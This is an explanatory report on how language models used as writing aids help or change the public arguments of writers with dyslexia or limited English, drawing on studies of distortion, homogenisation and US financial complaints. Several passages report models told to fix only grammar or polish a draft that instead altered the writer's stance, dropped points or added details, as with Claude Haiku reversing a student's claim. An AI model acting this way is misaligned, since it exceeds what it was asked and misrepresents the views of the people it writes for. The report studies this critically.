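# Language models as writing aids in public argument: whom they help and what they change

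## Why fluent writing counts in public argument, and what a model does to a draft

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text and can then write new text in reply to an instruction. People use these models through chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, or through buttons in email and word-processing programs, and many want help with their own writing. Some of that writing is public argument, such as a complaint to a company, a petition, a letter to a newspaper, a comment on a council's plans or a post about immigration. Some people find writing hard because of a disability, a second language, little schooling or little practice. For these less fluent writers, a model's help may determine whether anyone considers their argument at all, but it can also change the argument.

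Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, say that more than one billion people use large language models each week. Citing a 2025 usage study by Chatterji and colleagues, they name writing, editing and generating ideas as the most common use. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, say that hundreds of millions of people draft and refine text with these models. Such totals count a thank-you email along with a letter to the council, so they give only a loose idea of how much public argument passes through a model. Practised writers use models too. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that estimates models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

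Here is an invented comment on a council's plan to cut a bus service.

> They want stop the 14 bus after 7 in evening and I am against. My shift in the hospital finish 9.30 so how I go home, it is 4 km and no light on the road by the quarry. Last winter they cut already the Sunday bus, they said only for some months, but it never came back. If it is the money then maybe a smaller bus, I don't know. But not nothing.

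And here, also invented, is the kind of text a model might return when the writer asks for an improved version.

> I am writing to express my strong opposition to the proposed withdrawal of evening services on route 14. As a hospital worker whose shift ends at 9.30 p.m., I rely on this route to travel home safely; the alternative is a four-kilometre walk along an unlit road. The council has already discontinued the Sunday service, and further cuts would leave many essential workers stranded. I urge the council to reconsider and to explore sustainable alternatives.

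The model changed the wording throughout, as the writer asked. It also hardened the stance, meaning the position a text takes and how strongly. The writer opposed the cut but would have settled for a smaller bus, whereas the polished text has "strong opposition" and a vague request for alternatives. The model changed the facts too. It left out that the council had promised the Sunday cut would be temporary and had broken that promise, which is probably the comment's most awkward point for the council. It also added "many essential workers" whom the writer never mentioned.

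If the model had changed only the wording, any difference in the council's response would be a clear example of the fluency gap, which is the difference in how readers receive an argument that comes from how well its author worded it when the content is equal. Economists who study complaints look for this kind of presentation effect, in which clearer or more professional wording of the same facts leads to a better outcome. The bus comment shows why it is hard to keep the content equal.

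### What wording does to a reader

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is a psychological account of when the surface of a message matters. "Elaboration" here means thinking about what one reads. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Petty (2020) writes that people do more of it when the question affects them personally, nothing distracts them, they must answer for their judgement, they know the subject, or they like to think. These readers take the central route. They ask whether the information is relevant and valid, and how good and how likely the promised consequences are. Readers with less motivation or ability take the peripheral route and use shortcuts. They may trust the first plausible piece of evidence or the one that is easiest to understand, warm to an attractive source, or count the arguments.

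Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 tuition experiment shows the two routes. Students read arguments for raising tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant but comparable one. Some read three strong arguments, some three weak ones, and some all six. Students whose own fees were at stake judged the arguments on their merits, while those reading about the distant university relied on the number of arguments, inferring that more is better.

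The experiment varied the number and quality of the arguments but not the prose, so it cannot show that polish persuades. The theory does, however, imply that wording matters on either route. A skimming reader can use clear, confident prose as a shortcut for judging the message. A careful reader needs clear prose because, for Petty and Cacioppo, weighing an argument takes ability as well as motivation. A councillor who cannot tell from the bus comment whether the Sunday service came back cannot weigh that point. Many readers also start out undecided about whether a message deserves their attention, and a garbled first line can convince them that it doesn't.

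Petty adds that opinions people form with little thought fade sooner, yield more easily to counter-argument and predict behaviour less well. Surface polish is therefore of limited use to a campaigner who hopes to change minds permanently. These weaknesses matter much less to someone making a complaint, because one official reads the text once, decides and closes the file.

### The objection that deliberation favours the articulate

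Deliberative democracy is the view that democracy requires citizens to give one another reasons as well as have equal votes. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), Lynn Sanders objected that this ideal calls for talk that is rational, contained and directed at a shared problem, and that some citizens have far more practice at such talk than others. Those citizens therefore seem to be deliberating already, and so to be the better democrats, while speech that is angry, extreme or openly self-interested looks like a failure to take part.

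*Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) explains that Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of the room, from internal exclusion, in which people are in the room but their words are given less weight because of unstated expectations about proper speech. Young thought that calm, neutral-sounding speech was often itself a rhetorical device for making an interested claim seem impartial. She observed that the groups faulted for lacking neutrality are mostly the less powerful ones. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Evergreen State College's *Norms of deliberation as culturally specific*, she traced unequal speech to people's style and their "internalized sense of one's right to speak" as well as to money and political power.

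Her remedy was for listeners to make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside critical argument. Greeting explicitly acknowledges the people one hopes to persuade. Rhetoric includes emotional and figurative language fitted to an audience. Storytelling lets others see what a situation is like from a position they do not occupy. Chambers draws the practical lesson that one should resist judging how sound a claim is by how its author expresses it.

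A polishing model does the opposite. It leaves listeners' expectations as they were and changes the speaker's words to meet them. The second version of the bus comment drops the quarry road and the abrupt "But not nothing", which are small pieces of storytelling and rhetoric in Young's sense. A hospital worker who wants the bus may well accept that loss, and there is a decent argument for doing so. Peter Levine, who teaches civic studies, agrees that privileged people have an edge in giving reasons, because they are good at it or can hire lawyers who are. But he points out that refusing to give any reasons is also a mark of privilege, and that ordinary people have a long history of demanding reasons from rulers. If he is right, it is valuable for more people to be able to put their case in a form that officials find hard to dismiss, and a chatbot is a much cheaper way to do that than a lawyer.

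Sanders raised a harder problem, which better prose does not obviously solve. She wrote that some people may go unheard however good their reasons and however skilfully they put them, because prejudice does not enter the discussion as a bad reason that a good one could defeat. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, observe that audiences take meaning from a speaker's body and the background they imagine for the speaker, as well as from the words. Readers can't see a writer's body, but they can still imagine a background, and they have little besides the prose to base it on, so a model that changes the prose may also change the person they picture. Sanders's argument leaves open whether that defeats the prejudice or merely hides its target.

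### The thought that finding the words is part of the thinking

An old line of thought holds that people form an argument partly by putting it into words, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the argument already exists. In *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts During Speech* (written around 1805), the German writer Heinrich von Kleist advises anyone stuck on a problem to start explaining it to the first acquaintance who comes along. His own example is his sister, who knows no algebra and need not say anything useful. He begins with an obscure notion, and it becomes clear as he works out how to finish the sentence he has started. He thinks the same happened when Mirabeau defied the king's messenger in June 1789. Mirabeau opened politely and, on Kleist's reading, did not yet know that he would end by speaking of bayonets.

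The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2022) estimates that half the ideas in an essay come to its author during the writing, and says that rewriting sentences exposes how incomplete the original ideas were. In *The Work of Writing*, the psychologists Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) propose that writing involves two processes. In one, writers rework content they have retrieved from memory. In the other, the content forms as they write, shaped by what they implicitly understand. A person who hands the writing to a model would skip the second process. There is little evidence so far that this does lasting harm. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* raises concerns about this loss among scientists, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of what happens when they hand their writing to AI.

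Kleist also describes the opposite case, which people who cite him on this tend to leave out. Sometimes, he writes, the mind finishes a thought before speech begins, and putting it into words only weakens the excitement that held it together. He describes reticent people at parties who suddenly speak up and say something unintelligible, and he thinks they probably had a striking idea that was clear in their own minds. A confused statement therefore doesn't prove that the idea behind it was confused. What a writer loses by using a writing aid depends on how developed the thought already is. The bus passenger knows exactly what is wrong with the plan and lacks only the English, but someone with a vague dislike of the plan who types "write something against the bus cuts" may never work out what they object to.

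### Kinds of help, and how much the model supplies

The help comes in several forms, which differ in what the person hands over.

| Kind of help | What the person provides | What the model provides |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | A finished draft | Spelling, agreement, punctuation |
| Polishing | A finished draft | Word choice, order and tone as well |
| Suggestions while typing | The text so far | The next words or sentences, to accept or ignore |
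| Drafting from notes | A description, a rating or bullet points | The whole text, often including reasons |
| Simplification | A finished text, often someone else's | Easier language, with all the content meant to stay |
| Summary | A finished text, often someone else's | A shorter version that omits content on purpose |

A model writes more of the text as its task moves from correcting grammar to drafting from notes. Simplification and summary belong on a different scale, because readers often ask for them and the risk is that content gets left out.

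Röttger and colleagues measured how readers' impressions of a writer change as a model does more of the writing. British writers wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions, and a model wrote another version from part of what they had supplied, which they could then edit. Separate readers rated both without knowing which was which. The gap between the two sets of ratings is distortion, a systematic difference between how writers and their opinions come across in their own words and in the model-assisted version. Averaged over 20 scales from 0 to 100, the gap was 10.5 points when the model received only a number for how far the writer agreed with a proposition, and 10.2 when it received the writer's reasons as bullet points. When it received the full paragraph, the gap was 6.0 if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it.

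Writers who gave the model their reasons in bullet points had their image distorted about as much as those who gave it only a number. Giving it sentences they had written cut the distortion by roughly half. Much of what readers pick up about a person seems to come from the phrasing, which notes leave out.

### How a model rewrites a draft

Even when a chatbot is given a full draft, it may change more of the text than one might expect. A human copy-editor changes some words and leaves the rest as they are, but a chatbot normally generates the whole text afresh. From the instruction and the draft, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come first, picks one, adds it to the input, and repeats the calculation until the text is complete. A sentence from the draft stays unchanged only if the chatbot picks its words again at every step.

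Small chances of change add up under this procedure. The bus comment has 74 words. If the program reproduced each word with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the whole comment would come through unchanged only about 48% of the time (0.99^74). Present models can copy far more reliably than that on request, and some editing tools avoid the problem by having the model list its changes, which ordinary software then applies to the original. A plain chat window has no such safeguard. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example in which Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was told to fix only the grammar of a student essay on self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which undermines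 the conclusion that America is not ready.

The words a model is most likely to produce depend heavily on a later stage of training. After the model has learned from its text collection, developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, an answer that scores *d* points above the other wins the comparison with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, the new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the text's score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

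The formula shows where a house style can come from. Suppose people prefer a formal opening ("I am writing to express") to a plain one in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, and suppose the model originally used each half of the time. With β at 0.5, the formal opening rises to 88% of the output. With β at 0.25, it rises to 98%, so an opening that loses more than a quarter of the comparisons ends up in nearly every letter. Real training only approximates this, and Abdulhai and colleagues cautiously cite work by Murthy and colleagues suggesting that such training may be one source of the loss of diversity in what models write. The people comparing answers can see that the second bus comment reads better, but they cannot ask the passenger whether the broken promise about Sundays was the main point.

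### Measuring how far a text has moved

Most researchers use text embeddings to measure how far a rewrite has drifted from its draft, or how alike many people's texts have grown. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have lists that lie close together. MiniLM-L6-v2, the program that Abdulhai and colleagues used, turns each text into 384 numbers. Developers train such programs on a very large number of pairs of related sentences, adjusting them to bring the lists for related sentences closer together and push those for unrelated sentences apart.

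The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. The highest possible score is 1. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so they score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is very similar, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0, which is unrelated. Comparing each draft with its own rewrite shows how far the rewrite moved from the draft. The average score over all pairs of texts by different people shows how alike the group's texts are. A rise in that average after people start using a model is evidence of homogenisation, which means that texts by different people become more alike.

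Similarity scores from embedding programs can miss a reversal of stance, which matters a great deal for arguments. "Cut the evening bus" and "Do not cut the evening bus" take opposite stances, but an embedding program will tend to place them close together because they share their topic and nearly all their words. A change of tone can also lower the score of a rewrite that kept every fact and the stance, and a score of 0.9 from one program does not mean the same as 0.9 from another. It is therefore safer to measure stance by having people, or a separate program that has been checked against people's judgements, place each text on a scale from against to for.

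## Writers with dyslexia and writers in a second language

Dyslexia is a learning difficulty that makes reading and spelling slow and error-prone, regardless of how well a person reasons. An adult with dyslexia may know what to tell the council and still put off the email for days. In *LaMPost*, Goodman and colleagues (2022) describe an email editor they built for such writers and tried out with 19 adults with dyslexia.

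In an ordinary email window, the prototype let writers ask for an outline of the main ideas, suggested changes, a rewrite of a selected passage or a subject line. Participants liked the rewrites and subject lines best. That makes sense, because someone who struggles with spelling and phrasing needs sentences more than advice, and a subject line is short enough to check at a glance.

The rewrites were harder to check. The model sometimes added details the writer had not given it, and it produced so many versions that some participants struggled to choose. One of them, comparing rewrites in three tones, said they "all look exactly the same to me". Goodman and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time might not be accurate enough for writers with dyslexia. These writers need more accuracy than most because they have to read closely to find mistakes, which is the work they hoped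 to avoid.

The researchers also found that knowing AI was behind the functions made no difference to participants' sense of autonomy, self-expression or ability to write a good email. That is mildly reassuring, but with 19 people only a large difference would have shown up. Writers can also feel in control of an email that doesn't sound like them to its recipient.

### Disabled writers since 2022

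LaMPost ran on LaMDA, a Google model that predates ChatGPT. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about accuracy is the one most likely to be out of date. But a better model would not necessarily help the participant who could not tell three tones apart.

Few researchers have repeated the exercise with current models. *DysLexLens* (Rezazadegan, Kia and colleagues, 2026) reports that dyslexic learners increasingly use AI tools to read, write and organise their studies, but that their experience of these tools remains "largely underexamined". The paper presents a method for analysing what these learners post in online forums.

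Some newer dyslexia research is about reading. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) had the model summarise 2,000 news articles in very easy English and then correct its own summaries until they met a readability target. After two rounds, the drift in meaning outweighed any further gain in readability. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot to improve the same letter may well have the same problem.

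There is plenty of testimony that AI helps people with dyslexia to write. In the *AI edition* (2025) of Dyslexia Voice, published by the charity Dyslexia Scotland, one contributor calls AI a "patient writing partner". Another, Ross Duncan, thinks it can "level the playing field" if people use it wisely. These accounts show what users value, but people who tried a chatbot and gave up are less likely to write about it.

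The evidence is even thinner for other disabilities. In *Fluent*, Ghai and Mueller (2021), one of whom stutters, designed a writing tool for people who stutter. It highlights words in a speech that the user is likely to stumble on and suggests easier ones. It learns from at least five words that the user finds easy and five that they find hard, and then from which suggestions they accept or ignore. It identified difficult words with over 80% accuracy after fewer than 20 interactions, but all ten users in the test were simulated. Its suggestions could also change a speaker's claim at a public meeting, since its alternatives for "country" include "nation", "state" and "commonwealth".

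A related worry for autistic writers is that readers and detection software may mistake their own prose for a model's. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the evidence for this was anecdotal until recently. The paper concerns how others treat autistic people's unaided writing, so it does not show whether a model helps them write.

### Checking a rewrite one could not have written

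People who write in a second language also have trouble judging a rewrite. Kim and Kim (2023), in *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers*, interviewed 15 people who often write English emails with AI tools. Each first wrote an email with their usual software while thinking aloud. Twelve used Grammarly, and some used paraphrasing tools such as Wordtune, which offer several rewordings of a sentence. Seven also used a translator, changing the wording in their first language until the English looked better.

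Eleven of the 15 struggled to say exactly what they meant in English, even when they knew the literal meaning of the words. One had written "ratio" where English calls for "proportion", because Korean uses a single word for both, and an academic advisor got angry. Six found it hard to accept a paraphrase from the tools, mainly because they could not judge its tone. One could not tell whether a question to an advisor sounded polite or rude. Another worried that a boss might take "apply for leave" to mean resigning.

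Participants with better English, who needed the tools least, had less trouble using them. One, who writes about eight emails a day and reads many from native speakers, said that picking the right suggestion was easy.

The others found ways to check. Eight looked for sentences that people had written, in dictionaries, published papers or YouTube lessons, and two counted Google results. One stopped using Wordtune because it gave many suggestions without showing which was best. Some LaMPost participants had made a similar complaint. Seven had given up on getting a fully satisfying result, and three asked native-speaking friends or paid proofreaders when the text was important.

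Fifteen interviews can show what the difficulty is like, but not how common it is. The tools have also changed: Kim and Kim wanted software to explain its changes, perhaps in the user's first language, and chatbots now do this on request. This helps a good deal, but the explanation comes from the same model that made the change, so it may leave out anything the model missed.

Language researchers distinguish passive vocabulary, the words a person understands, from active vocabulary, the words they can produce. Passive vocabulary is usually larger, so people can often recognise a good sentence that they could not have written. This is the best argument for having a model polish a draft, because the writer only has to recognise good sentences. But it is harder for the writer to notice when a good sentence no longer expresses their opinion. The bus passenger can probably see that "I urge the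 council to reconsider and to explore sustainable alternatives" is correct, but needs a better feel for English to notice that it asks for less than "But not nothing" did.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model changes the meaning of one in ten of the letters it helps write. A fluent writer who catches nine in ten of these changes would send out a distorted letter 1% of the time, while a less fluent writer who catches four in ten would do so 6% of the time. If a better model changes the meaning of only one letter in a hundred, these rates fall to 0.1% and 0.6%. Both writers are much better off, but the less fluent one still misstates their own view six times as often, because the ratio depends on how well each writer can check the letters.

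*Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (Xiao, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving second-language speakers more say over the wording of their messages helps. Each of the 45 pairs consisted of a recent Chinese immigrant to the United States with middling English and a native English speaker who knew about housing. They had 30 minutes to discuss by text message which of two houses would suit a family, and each had information the other lacked. The immigrant typed in Mandarin, and software translated the messages into English.

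The pairs used one of three versions of the chat program. In the first, the immigrant could only mark each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the partner saw. In the second, the immigrant could edit the English before sending it. In the third, the immigrant could edit it too, and a language model supplied two paraphrases as hints.

Editing made the immigrants feel more in control of what they conveyed, but pairs who could edit reached less shared understanding. The immigrants rated their control at 5.95 on a seven-point scale when they could edit and 6.13 when they also had hints, against 4.34 with only the thumbs. Their partners' ratings hardly differed. Pairs who could edit also raised more topics. Afterwards, both members of each pair ranked five considerations by their importance to the family, and the researchers scored how closely the two rankings agreed, from 0 to 1.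 Pairs with only the thumbs scored 0.57, while pairs with editing scored 0.34 without hints and 0.33 with them.

A likely reason is that a partner who sees a thumbs-down knows the sentence may be wrong and can ask about it. With an edited sentence, the partner gets no such warning, even when the editor was unsure. The experiment was small, with about 15 pairs per version, and used a modest translation model. No group sent the translations without editing or rating them, so the study cannot show whether editing is worse than doing neither. Still, the results are a reason to tell readers when a translation may be wrong. In a letter to the council, a line such as "I wrote this in Tamil and used software to translate it" might serve the same purpose as the thumbs-down.

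### The pull towards American English

A rewrite that keeps the writer's claim can still change where the writer seems to come from. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked each of 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote without them.

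Indian and American texts were more alike when both groups had the suggestions, with their average embedding similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than the reverse, though both effects were small. The researchers also trained a simple program to identify a writer's country, and it was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the leave emails, which don't mention foods or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. That is only slightly better than labelling every assisted email "Indian", which would have been right about 55% of the time.

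Corrected grammar cannot be the whole explanation, because the errors flagged by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the fall among Indians was not statistically significant. Much of what disappeared was detail. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted writer mentioned lights, sweets and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". In a public argument, such details are often the evidence, as the quarry road was in the bus comment.

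The study is limited because only 24 Indians wrote without suggestions. Its similarity tests also pair each text with every text on the same topic from the other country and treat the pairs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Since 85% of the Indian participants had a degree, they were also not less fluent writers in any ordinary sense, and the pull affected people who could have written perfectly well without help.

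Polishing has a similar effect on politeness. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, posts and news texts, most of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. When told to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the models removed 37% of regional vocabulary, such as "prepone", 56% of regional grammar, such as "discuss about", and 71.5% of the expressions that mark politeness and social position. For example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly", which is brisker and much less deferential.

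The researchers' headline figure, a loss of about 10%, is an average over texts. The loss under the "professional" instruction was 53% when measured over the expressions themselves. The second figure is more informative here because the 1,490 texts contained only 624 such expressions, and most texts had none.

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss per text by 29%. Some of that reduction was cosmetic, since cases in which a word like "kindly" survived without its deference rose from 8% to 23% in one model's output. Forcing the models to copy the marked expressions worked better, reducing the loss by 47% on a subset of 200 texts. But Navneet and colleagues used no human readers and did not test the commercial models that most people use, so they could not say whether an Indian manager would find the rewrites rude.

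Asking a model for a particular variety of English can produce the wrong one. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), scholars who study the world's varieties of English describe asking for Nigerian English and getting Nigerian Pidgin, which is a different way of speaking. Someone petitioning a ministry in Abuja would want the formal Nigerian standard. One of the scholars argues that American English is now the only dominant standard in the formal prose that models write, and that even British English is giving way to it.

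Researchers' native languages were becoming harder to detect in their writing before most researchers had chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two models to guess a researcher's native language from the abstract of a paper. The models chose among eight options, counting American and British English separately, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The better model scored 72.8% on abstracts from 2015 or earlier and 63.3% on those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the drop came from 2016 to 2022, after machine translation had greatly improved. The later drop was too small to be statistically significant.

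When Utami and Sasano had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, though, the traces faded more than they had over the whole period. British authors' traces were among those that faded most, and the classifiers mostly mistook these authors for Americans. German, French and Italian authors came to use "the" and "a" less, moving closer to the habits of East Asian authors, so the shift is not simply towards native English. The samples were modest, with 50 abstracts per language and period, and the researchers inferred native language from names and affiliations.

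Some writers will want to lose the traces of a second language in their prose. In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers tended to take assisted writers for native speakers, and a writer who expects prejudice may be glad of that. Refusing help also carries a risk, because AI detectors often flag second-language writers' unaided prose as machine-written. *Style as a Confound* (2026) follows this pattern through earlier studies.

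### Effort, confidence, participation and outcome

When writers say a model helps them, they may mean that it saved them effort, gave them confidence, led them to write something they otherwise would not have, or got them a better result. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

The firmest numbers are on effort. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. The Indians accepted more suggestions but had to modify them more often, so they gained less speed from each one. Those times are for short texts by educated people, and they don't include the kind of checking that Kim and Kim's participants did in dictionaries and search engines. Xiao and colleagues asked people how hard they had worked and found no difference between editing a translation and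 only marking it.

Evidence about confidence comes mostly from what users say about themselves. In *Integrating DeepL Write and Claude AI to enhance argumentative writing competence*, engineering students in India who wrote arguments with Claude and DeepL Write, an editing tool, said that writing became easier and that they felt more confident. The largest sample comes from *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 816 published researchers between November 2023 and April 2024. Non-native English speakers used models for editing more often than native speakers, by about half a step on a six-step scale from "never" to "very frequently". They did not use them significantly more for drafting, so they seem to have wanted help polishing their text.

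Several respondents to a survey by Liao and colleagues said that models "level the playing field" by letting them spend less time on tedious editing and express their ideas more precisely in English. One neurodivergent respondent described writing more confidently and productively. The respondents were self-selected. Liao and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors, and only about 1.6% clicked through to the survey.

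The survey could not show whether models bring new people into the discussion, because it included only researchers who had already published at least one paper and so missed anyone whose English had kept them out of journals. The experiments could not show this either, because they paid or invited people to write. Measuring participation requires records of people who wrote in unprompted, such as complaint files, which researchers can compare with how many people in the sender's area face a language barrier.

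Outcomes are the hardest to establish, and the results so far conflict. The pairs who edited their translations understood each other less well. In the longitudinal study *The cumulative effects of AI-generated feedback on syntactic development*, school pupils learning English who received extra AI feedback over repeated rounds improved their overall writing scores and made fewer part-of-speech errors. At first they struggled to understand the dense comments, but around the fifth round they began to use them more strategically. This suggests that people can learn to evaluate a model's advice. But the pupils had to decide how to use comments on their own drafts, and someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot and sends the result gets little of that practice.

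Evidence of that quality is uncommon. Most studies of AI and second-language writing rely on perceptions, correlations or brief exposure to the tools, according to *From tool to scaffold*, a 2026 study of Saudi learners of English. Even a reliable rise in essay scores would not show whether a clearer letter gets a refund or saves an evening bus service, because the person deciding has something to lose by agreeing.

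## Complaints to US financial firms

Complaints to banks are a hard test of whether better writing gets people anything, because a bank loses money when it refunds a disputed fee. In the United States, many of these complaints go through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards them to the firm. The firm usually replies within 15 days and chooses a label for its reply. The main labels are "closed with monetary relief", "closed with non-monetary relief" (a change to the account's terms, for example) and "closed with explanation", which means the consumer got only an answer.

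Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They could use only complaints whose writers had agreed to publish the text, and they dropped any under 500 characters because their detection software needed at least that much. That minimum would have excluded the bus comment, at about 340 characters, and presumably excluded many complaints from people who find writing hard.

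### How many complaints a model helped write

The database does not record how people wrote their complaints, so Shin and colleagues ran each text through a commercial detector. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, identifies the detector as Winston AI. It looks for signs such as predictable wording and estimates the probability that a model helped write the text. Most scores fell near 0% or near 100%. Shin and colleagues compared complaints that scored 99% or more, which they labelled "Likely-AI", with those that scored 5% or less, which they labelled "Likely-Human".

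Almost no complaints reached 99% before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but 9.8% did by March 2024. Shin and colleagues sorted ZIP codes into five groups by the share of people who speak a language other than English at home, from about 4% in the lowest group to about 60% in the highest. The rise came earlier in the top two groups, though the five had more or less levelled out by 2024. This fits with people using models to get past a language barrier, although many people who speak Spanish at home also write excellent English.

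The detector probably missed a good deal of AI-assisted writing. In a test on 100 complaints from before ChatGPT, the originals scored 5 on average, and versions edited by ChatGPT scored 93. But a quarter of the edited versions scored below 96, so the 99% threshold would have missed at least that many. Light polishing is probably the hardest kind of help to detect, and it may be what many less fluent writers want.

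Winston AI flagged very few complaints before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms are less of a worry with it. A second detector, Originality.AI, flagged about 3% in the months before the release and 11% by March 2023. The two detectors agreed on 94.1% of the complaints, but because both labelled the great majority human, they could still have disagreed about many of those that either one flagged. Random mislabelling would usually make the flagged and unflagged complaints look more alike, which would hide a difference in relief rather than create one.

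### Relief with and without a model

After ChatGPT's release, firms gave some form of relief to 49.3% of Likely-AI complaints and 39.9% of Likely-Human ones, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. The gap roughly halved once Shin and colleagues controlled for the issue, month and ZIP code of each complaint.

The measure of success is also imprecise, because it combines money with all other relief and depends on firms' own labels. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026), lawyers report that the agency found firms had interpreted the "non-monetary relief" label inconsistently.

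Comparing similar complaints can still mislead, because people who use a chatbot may differ from other complainants in ways the database doesn't record. They may be more persistent and would have done better than others even without one, or they may struggle with official letters and would have done worse.

### The instrumental-variable estimate

Economists try to get around this problem with an instrumental variable, or instrument, a factor that makes people more or less likely to take some action but affects the outcome in no other way.

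In a hypothetical example, 10% of complainants use a model in one set of towns and 5% do in another, and the towns are otherwise alike. Firms grant relief to 40.35% of complaints from the first set and 40% from the second. The extra 5 percentage points of model users must account for the extra 0.35 points of relief, so using a model raised each user's chance of relief by 0.35 / 0.05, or 7 points. This calculation doesn't require knowing who is persistent, because persistent people are equally common in both sets of towns.

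Shin and colleagues ran a two-stage calculation with two instruments, both from census survey figures for 2017 to 2021. One was the share of an area's households with internet access, since people without it can't easily use ChatGPT. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, since they may have more to gain from help with English.

In the first stage, they predicted the probability that each complaint was Likely-AI from the two instruments, the month, the state, the product, the issue, and the area's income, education, employment and number of households. They then subtracted this prediction from the actual outcome (1 for Likely-AI, 0 for Likely-Human) and rescaled the difference to get the residual. The residual is large when someone used a model even though nothing about their area or complaint made that likely, so it should reflect whatever is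 unusual about the person.

In the second stage, they estimated how the chance of relief depended on model use, the residual, the same background facts and an embedding of the complaint's text. The residual should account for hidden differences between people, so the remaining effect of model use should come from the model's help. This effect was 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

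The residual had a small negative effect. Leaving aside the benefit of a language model, people whose use of one was unexpected were slightly less likely to win relief than others with similar complaints. Shin and colleagues call this negative selection and conclude that people who were likely to fail without help were also more likely to use a language model.

This method fails if the neighbourhood figures affect relief other than through the use of language models, for instance if firms treat people from immigrant areas worse. Shin and colleagues checked for this with 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Neither instrument predicted relief to a statistically significant degree. In the 2025 version of the paper, which did not control for the text of the complaints, internet access used alone marginally failed this test.

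### How far to trust the 6.9 points

A rough calculation suggests that the neighbourhood figures cannot support such a precise estimate. By Shin and colleagues' first-stage figures, even at the 9.8% peak, model use would be only about 1.5 points higher in an area where 60% of people speak another language at home than in one where 4% do. If each extra user gained 6.9 points, the relief rate in the first area would be about 0.1 points higher. Chance alone typically makes the relief rates of two groups of about 49,000 complaints, a fifth of those in this analysis, differ by about 0.3 points, so the effect that the method relies on is too small to detect.

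The test on older complaints has the same weakness. Its margin of error is wide enough to include a direct difference of about half a point between those two areas, several times the difference needed to produce the whole 6.9-point result.

The narrow interval must then come from something else, most likely the mathematical form of Shin and colleagues' equations. The estimate hardly changed whether they used internet access, language or both, but it changed a lot when they altered the equations. The 2025 version put the effect at 10.3 points, and a variant with linear equations in both stages put it at 29.6. When they allowed for which company received the complaint, the effect in that version shrank by more than half but remained positive.

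In one of the paper's supporting checks, relief rates rose 5.7 points more after ChatGPT's release in areas with at least one Likely-AI complaint than in areas with none. If a tenth of an area's complainants used a model and each one's chance of relief rose by 6.9 points, the area's rate would rise by only 0.7 points, so most of the 5.7-point difference must have some other cause.

Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that complaints from low-income and African American ZIP codes were 30% less likely to end in a payment. The gap barely existed under the Obama administration and grew substantially under the first Trump administration. Shin and colleagues controlled for income but not race. If the treatment of neighbourhoods can change with the government, a test that found no problem in data from 2017 to 2022 does not rule one out in 2023.

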